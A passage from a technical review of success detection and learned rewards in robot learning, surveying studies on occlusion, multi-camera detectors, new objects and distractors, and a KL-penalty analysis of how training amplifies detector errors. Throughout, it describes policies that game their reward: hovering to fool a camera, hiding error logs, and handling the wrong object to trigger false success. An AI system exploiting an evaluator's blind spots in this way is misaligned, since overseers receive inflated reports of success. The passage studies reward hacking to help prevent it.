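A more practical idea is to tell the learning program what the evaluators could and couldn't see. If the program also knows what they believe about the hidden parts, it can sometimes work out the true values from their choices. In the grasping example, the program would know that a covered object stands for a real grasp with probability 0.8 and a hovering hand with probability 0.2. If g and h are the values of these two outcomes, the evaluators' choices reveal only that

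0.8g + 0.2h = 0.8

The correct values, g = 1 and h = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do g = 0.75 and h = 1, which make hovering the better outcome. Lang and colleagues show that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data. Here, episodes that end with the held object in plain view would remove the ambiguity, because they would establish that holding the object is worth 1, and the equation then gives h = 0.

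Their examples involve software instead of robots. An agent installs programs on a computer, and the evaluator reads only a log of the results. In one example, the agent hides the error messages from a failed installation, which is deceptive inflation. In another, it fills the log with details the user doesn't want, to prove that the installation worked, which is overjustification. The theory applies to a camera as well as to a log, but it is about people with fixed beliefs, and the authors didn't test it on a robot.

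### A vision-language model with the same blind spot

In 2025, the Stanford student project tested whether a policy would exploit the same weakness when a vision-language model gave the reward. The task was simpler than grasping, since a simulated robot arm only had to move its gripper to a red target. At each step, the open model Gemma-3 received an image of the scene and a description of the goal, then output a score.

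Before training any policy on these scores, the students checked how well they matched the gripper's real distance to the target. When the gripper and the target were equally far from the camera, the correlation between the score and closeness was 0.6. When one was directly behind the other from the camera's view, it was −0.2, so the scores were no guide to distance. For random positions it was 0.1. All three tests used the same kind of scene and the same model, so the difference points clearly to depth as the cause.

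The students then trained a policy on the scores and tested it with 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final gripper positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight through the target. From the camera, the gripper seemed to be at the target, but it was in front of or behind it. Only 7% of attempts ended within 0.05 units of the target, the distance that counted as success.

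To prevent this, the students gave the model a front view in half of the parallel simulations and a side view in the other half, though they call the method random camera angles. The success rate rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12 units of the target. The clustering along the line of sight largely disappeared.

The invented grasping example shows why this can work. Suppose that half of the episodes are judged from a front camera and half from a side camera, and that the side camera always shows the true outcome. Hovering now earns 0.8 with the front camera and nothing with the side camera, an average of 0.40. Normal grasping earns 0.48 with the front camera and 0.60 with the side camera, an average of 0.54, so it becomes the better choice. This depends on the policy having no information about which camera will be used to judge it. If it receives that camera's image, it could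 learn to hover in front of whichever camera is in use.

The students said their fix was specific to this environment and expected it to fail in many others. They had tested only one robotic task, and each training run took more than 30 hours, so they could do only a few. The 41% also means most attempts failed by the original standard, so the line-of-sight exploit can't have been the only problem with the scores. The study is still useful because the students measured the weakness before training and then found that the policy's errors were in the same direction.

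Changing the camera at random also has drawbacks. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a video model to reward simulated robots filmed from four directions, 90 degrees apart. Front views often scored higher than others because more of the robot was visible, even when its behaviour was no better. Luo and colleagues also point out that adding more random directions leaves fewer examples from any one informative view. Their method uses comparisons between videos from different directions to train a separate reward model on the robot's joint positions and other state readings, which partly cancels out the effect of the viewpoint.

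### Averaging cameras or combining them

A laboratory with several cameras can also use all of them for every judgement. *RMTL* (2026) describes a system that scores each moment from six fixed cameras and uses the average as the reward, partly because the gripper may hide the cube from some cameras. In one example, the vision-language model gave substantially different scores to the six views of the same moment.

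Averaging the scores from several cameras reduces the reward for fooling one of them. If a hovering hand scores 0.8 from one camera and 0 from five others, its average is 0.13. But an average gives a blocked view the same weight as a clear one. If a failed grasp scores 0.1 from a camera with a clear view and 0.8 from one that shows only the back of the hand, the average is 0.45, even though the first view was enough to identify the failure. Taking the lowest score would reject this failure, but it would also reject a real grasp whenever one camera had a bad view.

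Averaging can still help when one camera is better placed than the other. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a robot that compares possible movements by scoring images of their predicted results. Averaging the scores from two cameras corrected the weaker camera's mistakes about which object to pick up and kept all of the better camera's correct choices. However, this tested choosing objects before moving, not judging whether a grasp had worked.

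A detector that receives both images together can, in principle, learn which one to rely on. Tu and colleagues tested this by adapting Robometer, a reward model trained partly on comparisons between attempts. Robometer processes frames in order, and each part of the input can draw only on earlier parts. With two cameras, the second camera's frame could therefore use information from the first, but the first couldn't use information from the second. Tu and colleagues let frames taken at the same moment use each other's information, and gave the model each camera's position and direction.

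For each of four simulated tasks, they trained a separate version on 420 episodes and tested it on 120 others. One camera's position varied, and the second camera stayed fixed. The table gives the average error in the model's progress score, which runs from 0 to 1, for camera directions like those used in training. The first two columns of results come from a version of Robometer that they adapted using images alone.

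| Task | One camera | Two cameras, averaged | Two cameras, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.033 |
| Push a cube | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Stack two cubes | 0.140 | 0.145 | 0.046 |
| Insert a peg | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.028 |

For picking up a cube, averaging in a second camera's score made almost no difference, but combining the two cameras' images reduced the error by more than two-thirds. For stacking, averaging made the result slightly worse. A second view therefore isn't enough if the detector scores each image separately.

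Combining the views accounts for only part of the improvement, because the combined model also had information about camera positions. In a separate test on the cube-picking task with one camera, that information reduced the error by about 21% when the camera's field of view changed. This is much less than the improvement in the table, so most of the gain probably came from using the two images together. On three tasks with a real robot, which had one fixed camera and one on its wrist, the full method had an error about 21% lower than averaging did, which is a useful gain but smaller than in simulation.

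Tu and colleagues say that information about the camera's position can help a model interpret what is visible but can't recover what is hidden. Only another view can do that. A policy trained against the combined model might still find positions in which both views are misleading. Their tests don't measure that risk, because they evaluate progress scores on recorded episodes.

### How well general models use several views

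The model in those tests was trained for one task and one camera arrangement. A general vision-language model has to work out how the images fit together. *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with 1,708 multiple-choice questions about real robot scenes. Most questions included a pair of images from different cameras. People answered 91.0% correctly, while GPT-5, the best model tested, answered 56.4% correctly. Random guessing gave about 20%.

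The models had particular trouble finding the same object in two images. GPT-5 answered 29.0% of these questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 39.5%, compared with 95.0% for people. A side view of a grasp is useful for success detection only if the model can tell which object in it is behind the hand in the front view. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Both models did better on questions about the distances between objects. GPT-5 answered 55.2% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.2%, compared with 94.0% for people. These scores alone don't show how much the second view contributed. For success detection, Guardian's test with several cameras remains the best evidence that extra views help a vision-language model.

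Google DeepMind wants its Gemini Robotics-ER models, which plan a robot's tasks and check its progress, to make judgements using several cameras. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a test of success detection with separate sets of episodes for one camera and for several. In one example, the model must judge whether a robot has moved a pack of biscuits from a basket to a shelf, next to a blue bowl. No single camera shows enough to tell, so the model has to combine the views to answer reliably.

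The test also measures whether an answer arrives in time. In the real-time version, the model judges images five times a second, and its latest answer counts until the next one arrives. A slow model can therefore be wrong even if every answer was correct for the image it received, because the object may have slipped in the meantime. Adding cameras can improve the view, but processing the extra images may slow the model down.

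The report on *Gemini Robotics 1.5* also gives the causes of failure in eight long tasks on two-armed robots. When Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 directed the robot, ending a step too early or too late caused failure in 4% of cases, while wrong plans and failed movements each caused failure in 9%. With the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending a step at the wrong time caused failure in 6% of cases. Success detection was the smallest of the three problems for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 in these tasks, though nobody was training a policy to exploit it.

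In April 2026, Graesser and Xu reported in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that the model detects success better than the previous version, both with one camera and with several. In their demonstration, a robot puts a blue pen into a black pen holder while the model follows the task from more than one camera. They warn that the single-camera and multi-camera tests use different episodes, so the two scores can't be compared. Measuring the benefit of extra views would require judging the same episodes twice, once with all the cameras and once with some removed, as the Guardian experiment did.

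The next version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out in July 2026 and judges success from continuous video instead of separate snapshots. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that this helps it catch slips and other failures mid-task. The model placed video frames in the correct one of five levels of progress 57.4% of the time. On a test of finding when a particular event happens, its accuracy was 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds.

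Video can help with occlusion because an object that the robot hasn't grasped comes back into view when the hand moves away. If the robot keeps its hand still in front of the object, a longer recording from the same camera won't reveal the gap between the hand and the object.

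## Unseen objects, distractors and changed scenes

A detector can also fail when the camera has a clear view, because the scene differs from those in its training data. Four kinds of change are easy to confuse: the robot may have to grasp an object that was not in the training data, the scene may contain a distractor (an object the instruction does not name), the camera position or lighting may change, or the instruction may describe the task in new words. Each change removes different evidence, so a detector that handles one may still fail on another.

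| Change | What the detector loses | More likely error |
|---|---|---|
| New target object | A familiar appearance, or a reading above the threshold | Missed success |
| Added distractor | The assumption that whatever the robot moved was the requested object | False success |
| Moved camera or new lighting | The usual position and colour of things in the image | Either, depending on the detector |
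| New wording | The learned link between the words and the outcome | Missed success if the meaning is the same, false success if the words now name another object |

Which changes cause errors also depends on the type of detector. A finger-gap sensor uses neither a camera nor an instruction, so moving the camera or rewording the instruction does not affect it, but it reports success whether the gripper holds the requested object or a distractor.

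### Grasping a new object and recognising the grasp

A robot's reported success rate on new objects depends on both the policy and the detector, and a low rate doesn't show which of them failed. Suppose that a detector normally catches 95% of successes and passes 5% of failures. With a new kind of mug it still passes 5% of failures but catches only half of the successes, because a gripper holding this mug looks unlike the successes in its training set. If the policy grasps the mug in 80% of attempts, the reported rate is

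0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 41%.

Now suppose that the detector works as well as before and the policy grasps the mug in only 40% of attempts. The reported rate is

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 41%.

The first robot needs a better detector, because practice with the old one would favour whichever ways of holding the mug that detector recognises. The second robot needs more practice. A person can tell the two cases apart by labelling a small sample of attempts.

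QT-Opt's 96% success rate on unseen objects mainly reflects the policy rather than the success detector, because the drop test doesn't need to recognise the object. The exception is small objects, which the test may have missed.

An image classifier may depend much more on the object. If it has learned what the training objects look like in the gripper, it will tend to miss successful grasps of new ones. If it relies on closed fingers instead, it will work on new objects but also count an empty gripper as a success. Good results on successful grasps of unseen objects are therefore weak evidence that the classifier generalizes, unless the test also includes failed grasps of the same objects.

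### Stacking and nesting unseen objects

Scalise, Thomason and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Success Detection using Static Object Data*, tested detection on its own. A person placed each object in a robot arm's gripper, and the arm released it 3 cm above a second object. The detector then had to determine whether the first object had ended up in or on the second. Its input was the difference between two images taken from the same position, before and after the drop, by an RGB-D camera, which records colour and depth. The objects came from a standard set of household items, and none appeared in both the training and test data.

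Colour and depth can both be poor evidence of success. When a spoon with a red handle stood in a red cup, the colours barely changed, and the shiny metal made the depth reading noisy. The camera-only detector missed successes with a marble in a cup, because the marble was too small to show up clearly, and with a screwdriver in a cup, because its tip was reflective.

Scalise and colleagues therefore gave the detector five stock photographs of each object and short descriptions from online workers, such as "small black sphere". In another version, they first trained the part of the detector that uses this information on people's opinions about which objects could go in or on which others. The table gives accuracy on 60 test pairs for each relation.

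| Information used | "In" | "On" |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 77% | 53% |
| Camera and object data | 74% | 59% |
| Camera and object data, with people's opinions | 77% | 59% |
| Object data and people's opinions, no camera | 79% | 55% |

Object data corrected the errors with the marble and the screwdriver, but the overall benefit was small. Accuracy for "on" rose by 6 points, or about four pairs, while repeated training runs typically differed by 6 to 10 points. Accuracy for "in" did not improve on the test pairs, though it rose slightly on a separate development set.

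The paper's headline gain of up to 57 points is measured against a baseline that always gave the same answer and was right for only 20% of the "in" pairs. Always giving the other of the two possible answers would have been right for 80%, slightly more than any detector in the table. All the detectors were at least 85% accurate on the training pairs, so much of what they had learned did not carry over to new objects.

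The version in the last row of the table had no picture of what the robot had done, yet it was about as accurate for "in" as the versions that had one. It used object data to predict what usually happens with such objects. That prediction would be useless as a reward, because it stays the same whatever the policy does. Object data can also produce false successes. When the robot dropped a banana onto a tin of meat, the camera-only detector correctly answered no, but adding object data changed the answer to yes. People had judged that a banana could rest there, but the robot could not balance it reliably.

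### SuccessVQA: success as a question

The data used to train a vision-language model is a larger and more varied source of prior knowledge. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) tested whether this knowledge makes a detector more robust to new tasks and scenes. Their method, SuccessVQA, treats success detection as visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image or video.

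The success detector was a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a DeepMind model. To make training examples, people marked the moment of success in each recording. A program then cut the recording into clips of about seven seconds, took eight frames from each, and added a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" The correct answer was yes if the task was complete at the end of the clip. Training adjusted the parts of Flamingo that process images and left its language layers unchanged.

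Du and colleagues trained a separate version of their detector for each of three domains: a simulated house, a real robot and videos of people. In the first two, they compared it with detectors that other teams had built specifically for the same tasks. The scores below are balanced accuracy, so 50% is no better than guessing.

In the simulated house, software agents followed instructions such as fetching a book from another room. The training set contained about 547,000 recordings.

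| Test | Purpose-built detector | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings of familiar tasks | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Familiar tasks, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New tasks, new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |

People score about 88% on this measure because they sometimes disagree about whether an agent succeeded. By that standard, both detectors did well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the purpose-built detector did no better than chance, and Flamingo was only somewhat better. One new task was to arrange objects in a square, while the training instructions had mentioned arcs and triangles but never squares. Others involved an unfamiliar object, such as a train engine, or an unfamiliar action, such as hitting. The score combines all these tasks, so it doesn't show whether new objects or new words caused more of the errors.

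### A moved camera and extra pegs

In the robot experiments, a real arm inserted a small, medium or large gear in a basket or removed it, which made six tasks. People steered the arm through about 102,000 demonstrations and labelled each one for all six tasks. Du and colleagues trained one Flamingo detector on all the tasks, while the purpose-built system had a separate image classifier for each. Both learned from images taken by a camera at the front of the basket. One test used a camera at the back instead. The other kept the front camera but added two pegs and a board to the basket. The table averages the results over the three gear sizes.

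| Scene | Task | Purpose-built detectors | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Insert | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| | Remove | 98.1% | 84.2% |
| Back camera | Insert | 60.7% | 90.2% |
| | Remove | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| Extra pegs and board | Insert | 81.9% | 94.1% |
| | Remove | 93.3% | 83.6% |

The figures for the familiar scene are probably too high for both systems, because that test included all the training episodes. Even so, moving the camera clearly hurt the purpose-built classifiers far more. Their scores for inserting medium and large gears fell to 53% and 51%. Their training had included altered copies of the images, a common way to make a classifier less sensitive to its surroundings, but altering a picture taken from the front doesn't show what the basket looks like from behind.

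Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error increased, but the scoring rule limits which it could be. An episode counted as a success only if the classifier judged the task incomplete in the first image and complete in the last. If the new view made a classifier give the same answer to every image, it would reject every episode and have a balanced accuracy of 50%. A classifier that guessed separately for each image would accept a quarter of both successes and failures, and would also score 50%. Both would miss at least three-quarters of the successes. Used as a reward, the first would give the policy nothing to learn from, while the second would reward failures as often as successes.

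New lighting affects detectors in a similar way, but it changes colours and shadows instead of positions. If a detector subtracts a picture taken before the action from one taken afterwards, it is less sensitive to lighting that stays the same in both. But if the light changes between the two pictures, the subtraction can show a difference where nothing has moved. Scalise and colleagues expected their detector to be sensitive to such changes.

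The extra pegs hurt Flamingo's performance only slightly, but they were an easy kind of distractor because they changed the background while the robot still worked on the gears. The test doesn't show whether Flamingo would have detected the error if the robot had picked up a peg instead of a gear, or inserted a gear of the wrong size.

Flamingo was also consistently weak at judging removals, which Du and colleagues suggest was because it had five times as many training examples of insertion. With extra pegs in the basket, the purpose-built classifiers were still about 10 points better at judging removal. When both systems were trained on only 100 to 200 episodes per task, Flamingo again did better on insertion (an average of 85%, against 76% for the classifiers) and worse on removal (81% against 93%). A pretrained model is therefore not always the better choice for a laboratory with few labels.

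The difference in accuracy mattered little when the detectors filtered demonstrations for a policy to copy. Flamingo was 95.0% accurate at detecting large-gear insertion in the familiar scene, and the purpose-built classifier was 99.1% accurate. The resulting policies succeeded in 30% and 33% of 100 attempts, respectively, a difference too small to be meaningful.

### Where SuccessVQA fell short

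The third domain was Ego4D, a collection of videos that people recorded with wearable cameras while cooking, cleaning or gardening. Its annotations mark the moment when an action starts to change an object, and Du and colleagues used this as the moment of success. Flamingo's accuracy was 99% on the training videos but 62% on new ones. The negative examples were frames from before the change, so the model mainly had to decide whether an action had happened yet, which could well be easier than recognising that someone had tried and failed.

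Flamingo also needed training in each domain. Without it, the model's accuracy was 50% on both the human videos and the simulated house, and giving it four examples with the question raised accuracy on the human videos only to 52%. Running the model during an episode took a lot of computation. None of the experiments trained a policy by reinforcement learning on Flamingo's answers. In the conference version of the paper, Du and colleagues call for more work on accuracy "to avoid reward hacking" before anyone uses such a model as a reward.

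General models have since become much better at this without special training. Pacaud and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly judged 80% of the actions in one set of real episodes and 79% in another. Special training can still fail to carry over to new settings. RoboFAC, a detector trained mostly on simulated failures, correctly judged only 25% and 52% of the actions in the same two sets. Extra training did not improve Chen's RoboJev on unseen labs either.

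### New words for the same task, and old words for another

Rewording an instruction may or may not change its meaning. Du and colleagues give the example of lifting "a rubber duck" and lifting "a toy duck object". A detector that has learned the first phrase misses a success if it rejects a correct lift described by the second. Paraphrases don't seem to have been a serious problem in the simulated house, where both detectors scored above 80% on tests of familiar tasks that included reworded instructions. The training data had half a million recordings of tasks that people had described in their own words, so it covered many ways of saying the same thing.

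A brief instruction can also make a long task look unfinished. Liang and colleagues gave Robometer a video of a robot making coffee, which involved picking up a pod, closing the lid and placing the cup. The progress score rose steadily when the instruction was detailed, but when it was brief the score stalled and sometimes fell, even though the robot was doing the right thing.

The opposite test keeps the video and changes the instruction so that the two no longer match. If the score stays high, the detector is measuring whether the robot did something competently rather than whether it did what was asked. *Dream2Reward* (2026) applied this test to a reward model for four tasks on a real robot. Successful clips scored lower with a mismatched instruction than with the right one, although the model had not been trained on mismatched pairs. A model may still fail to detect subtler mismatches.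 It might give a low score when a video of folding a towel is paired with an instruction to pour water, but a high one when the instruction names the wrong bowl.

### The wrong bowl

Liang and colleagues found this subtler kind of error when they trained a real arm with RoboReward. The arm was told to put a bowl on the table. The bowl stood among other objects in a tall dish rack, which blocked the gripper if it approached too low. The arm ran π₀, a general-purpose robot policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts before training. The researchers left π₀ unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a second network to steer its movements.

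In this run, 45 of RoboReward's 51 reported successes were false, largely because it gave 5 out of 5 when the robot handled something other than the target bowl. Each false success ended the episode, so the robot could not go back for the bowl.

The reward formula made this error especially attractive. Every step cost 1 point, minus the model's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cost was waived on the step that ended the episode as a success. Suppose that the score is 0.5 until the model reports success and 1 at that moment. Ignoring discounting, the total rewards are:

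| Episode | Total reward |
|---|---|
| No reported success in 240 steps | 240 × (−0.5) = −120 |
| Bowl on the table at step 80 | 79 × (−0.5) + 1 = −38.5 |
| Wrong object accepted at step 40 | 39 × (−0.5) + 1 = −18.5 |

The step counts are invented, except for the limit of 240. They illustrate that when the model accepts any object, the policy gets the most reward by handling whichever one is quickest to reach.

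After about 40 minutes of training, the policy trained with RoboReward succeeded in 11 of 20 trials (55%) and the one trained with Robometer in 17 of 20 (85%). With so few trials, the size of the gap is uncertain. The RoboReward policy still improved considerably on the original 20% success rate, perhaps because RoboReward's scores also rewarded some useful movements, such as avoiding the rack.

In a longer task, the robot had to put a toy or real corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on, and the reward model determined when it moved on to the lid. Success stayed at 20% with RoboReward and rose to 70% with Robometer. The original policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often scored this 5 out of 5. The policy trained with RoboReward dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack.

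The corn errors involved the right object in the wrong place, so confusion between objects can't explain all of RoboReward's false successes. Other models make similar mistakes with no distractor involved. Lee and colleagues show that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that failed to grasp a drawer handle and left the drawer closed, but only 2 when the robot opened the drawer. The model also gave 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was meant to place it.

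The model probably accepts the wrong bowl because it recognises the action but not which object the instruction names. Training on mismatched instructions doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose a video of a robot lifting a red bowl is paired once with the instruction to lift the red bowl and once with an instruction to open a drawer. A model can rate both pairs correctly by telling lifting from opening. It has to check the object only if the training data also pairs the video with an instruction to lift the blue bowl beside the red one.

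Half of Robometer's training comparisons between different tasks used two videos from the same dataset, so that the model could not rely on differences between laboratories. Liang and colleagues also included a dataset partly because its scenes contained similar objects, such as a lighter and a darker tray. This may be why Robometer produced no false successes in the bowl experiment.

It did not solve the problem in general. In the CriticHack drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, but Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes where the robot had opened the middle one. A model may pass the bowl test by telling a bowl from other kinds of object, but two drawers in the same cabinet look alike and are both called "drawer", so the model has to use the word "upper" to tell them apart.

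## How training turns detector errors into behaviour

A few false successes in a set of recorded episodes usually do limited damage, because the recordings don't change. But when a policy trains on the detector's output, each false success makes the behaviour that produced it more likely, so the next batch of episodes contains more of it. An error that affects one episode in a hundred at the start can eventually affect most episodes.

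### The policy that earns the most reward

With no restriction, training would push the policy towards whatever behaviour the detector scores highest. Many methods therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, which has often learned sensible behaviour from demonstrations. Training then maximises

E[r(τ)] − β KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here r(τ) is the detector's score for an episode τ, p₀(τ) is the probability that the initial policy produces that episode, and p(τ) is the probability after training. The first term is the average score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one:

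KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(τ) log(p(τ) / p₀(τ))

It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. A large β penalises change heavily, so 1/β measures how strongly training pushes for reward.

This problem has an exact solution. Take the policy

p\*(τ) = p₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) over all episodes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(τ) = β log(p\*(τ)/p₀(τ)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(τ) in the quantity that training maximises, and cancelling the terms in p₀, leaves

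β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the new policy, and the second is largest when p equals p\*. The best policy therefore multiplies each episode's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update in which the initial policy is the prior and the reward provides the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar short proof.

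The same formula works for kinds of outcome. If all episodes of one kind have the reward r꜀, their combined share of the total is multiplied by exp(r꜀/β)/Z. As 1/β increases, the logarithm of that share changes at the rate

r꜀ − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward over all episodes at that point. An outcome therefore grows at first exactly when its mean reward exceeds the overall mean. It doesn't have to score higher than a real success. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive this condition for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs, and Luo and colleagues use it to predict which mistakes a robot policy will learn.

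Real training only approximates the formula, which assumes that the policy can choose freely among episodes. A robot can't choose only the episodes in which the object happens not to slip. The formula also gives zero probability to any behaviour the initial policy never produces, whereas real training can create new behaviour. Some methods have no explicit penalty, although a short training run or a mostly frozen policy probably has a similar effect.

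### Hovering and grasping

Suppose that a robot's initial policy makes a true grasp in 10% of attempts, and that the detector gives these an average reward of 0.95. In another 5%, the hand hovers in front of the camera and hides the object, as in OpenAI's 2017 example, and the detector gives 0.90. The remaining 85% are obvious misses with a reward of 0.10. The overall mean is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.225

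so both true grasps and hovering will grow. At 1/β = 3, the formula multiplies their shares by exp(2.85) = 17.3 and exp(2.70) = 14.9, and the share of misses by exp(0.30) = 1.35. The results are 1.73, 0.74 and 1.15, and dividing each by their sum, 3.62, gives the new shares.

| Outcome | Reward | Initial share | Share at 1/β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True grasp | 0.95 | 10% | 48% |
| Hovering | 0.90 | 5% | 21% |
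| Miss | 0.10 | 85% | 32% |

The detector ranks the three outcomes correctly, and training makes the robot succeed almost five times as often. Training also makes hovering four times as common, because hovering scores much higher than the misses it replaces. Someone who monitored only the success rate would not notice the increase in hovering.

In this case, stronger optimisation eventually helps. Hovering peaks at about 26% when 1/β is near 6, where the average reward has risen to 0.90. Beyond that point, hovering scores below average, so it declines.

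The outcome is very different if hovering scores 0.98, slightly more than a true grasp:

| 1/β | True grasps | Hovering | Misses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 45% | 25% | 30% | 0.70 |
| 7 | 61% | 38% | 1% | 0.95 |
| 23 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 9% | 91% | 0% | 0.98 |

Up to 1/β = 3, the change from 0.90 to 0.98 makes little difference. True grasps then peak at about 61%. Hovering becomes more common than true grasps once 1/β passes about 23, and at 1/β = 100 the robot grasps the object slightly less often than it did before training. The average reward rises throughout, so the training curve doesn't show the decline in true grasps.

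### Why a rare error can matter

Hovering starts at half the share of true grasps and has a reward advantage of 0.03. It catches up when exp(0.03/β) = 2, which gives 1/β = log 2 / 0.03 ≈ 23. In general, if true grasps start with share g, the false success starts with share h, and its reward is higher by δ, the crossing point is

1/β = log(g/h) / δ

Making the false success rarer in the initial policy delays the point at which it overtakes true grasps, but the delay is proportional only to the logarithm of the reduction factor. If hovering started at 0.5% instead of 5%, it would overtake true grasps at 1/β = 100. At 0.05%, it would do so at about 177. A behaviour with a 0.05% share would most likely not appear at all in a test set of 500 episodes from the initial policy.

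The advantage δ matters more. Halving it to 0.015 doubles the optimisation needed in every case, and hovering never catches up if it scores below a true grasp. Under strong optimisation, the most important property of a detector is therefore which episodes it scores highest.

Average scores can mislead because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, a few episodes with extremely high rewards can dominate under strong optimisation. Suppose that hovering still averages 0.90, but half of the hovering episodes score 0.80 and the other half score 1.00. The higher-scoring half starts with a share of only 2.5%, but it overtakes true grasps at 1/β = log 4 / 0.05, or about 28.

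Choosing among a policy's proposals has a similar effect, even without training. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes robots that generate several possible actions, score the predicted results with a reward model and carry out the best one. Suppose a robot draws ten candidates from the initial policy above and hovering scores 0.98. The robot picks hovering whenever at least one candidate hovers, which has probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. It also picks a true grasp 40% of the time. With twenty candidates, hovering rises to 64% and true grasps fall to 32%.

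Current reward models give high scores to some failures that look like progress. Tian and colleagues compared three models with people's judgements of real robot videos. When judging pairs of attempts, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs that involved picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of pairs that involved tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one video from their laboratory, a robot was told to lift a lid and set it on the table without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl with the lid, but all three models gave it high rewards.

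One proposed cause of false success detections is the shortage of recorded failures. A model trained almost entirely on successful demonstrations can learn that an object moving towards its target means success, because this is true in nearly all of its training videos.

### A nut that never reached the peg

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reward rising without success. A simulated robot had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL received the instruction and images of the episode so far, and output 1 for complete or 0 for incomplete. These outputs were the policy's only reward.

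Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but true success stayed at zero. In tasks like this one, the model often signalled success too early, sometimes while the robot was still picking up the object. Gumbsch and colleagues queried the model for a reward at every step to make the problem easier to see, but in their main experiments they used the model only once per episode, at the end.

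Their measurements on correct demonstrations help explain the result. With the original instruction, the model accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg, but only 0.6% of those in which it was. An unfinished attempt was therefore about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one. If the policy's own episodes were similar, training with the reweighting rule should make real successes less common. The 5.3% false positive rate is a serious problem only because the true positive rate is even lower.

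### Rewriting the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the vision-language model unchanged and rewrites the instruction before training starts. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete:

1. A program cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the first frame and end at successive later frames. A demonstration with 100 frames gives 100 clips, labelled by whether the task is complete in the last frame.
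2. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates, one demonstration and five misjudged clips, and writes a new instruction.
3. The detector judges the clips again with the new instruction.
4. The program keeps the new instruction if its score is better, and otherwise returns to the old one.
5. Steps 2 to 4 run 100 times, after which the instruction stays fixed.

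The score for an instruction is

true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the detector rejects. Accepting one more unfinished clip in a hundred does as much harm as missing every success.

Under this weighting, an instruction that makes the detector always answer 0 scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, because its true negative rate is 1 and its true positive rate is 0. To score higher, an instruction needs a false positive rate below a hundredth of its true positive rate. Even one that recognised every success would not score higher if it accepted 1% of failures. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovered once it reached this degenerate solution, so they ran it ten times per task, using two models to write the instructions, and kept the best result.

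The table shows how the detector judged the demonstration clips before and after this search, with three demonstrations per task.

| Task | Successes accepted, before | Successes accepted, after | Failures accepted, before | Failures accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Nut onto peg | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Box pulled with stick | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |
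| Square nut onto square peg | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |

In the stick task, the detector started at the degenerate solution of rejecting everything. In the last task, the detector recognised even fewer successes with the rewritten instruction than with the original, but the policy trained with the rewritten one did better. That fits the earlier evidence that false successes do more harm than missed ones.

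The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. The search chose each instruction for its results on these same clips, and the hundreds of clips come from three demonstrations, so most are near-copies. More importantly, every "failure" among them is the unfinished part of a successful attempt. None shows a dropped object or a hand hovering in front of the camera, so the search can't make the detector robust to exploits that the policy discovers later.

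The rewritten instructions mostly describe what a finished task looks like, such as a grey, circular nut resting on the peg with no visible gap. Others rely on details that merely accompany success. For a task that required closing a box with its lid, one instruction was to check whether the gripper had lifted the box and a green dot was visible on top, with no mention of the lid. Another described a blue stick as red. Gumbsch and colleagues argue that such descriptions can suit the model's perception better than accurate ones. The odd wording did no visible harm in the box task, where policies trained with three different instructions reached similar success rates. However, they warn that an instruction may overfit to the demonstrations and fail if the visual conditions change.

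### What the new instructions did for training

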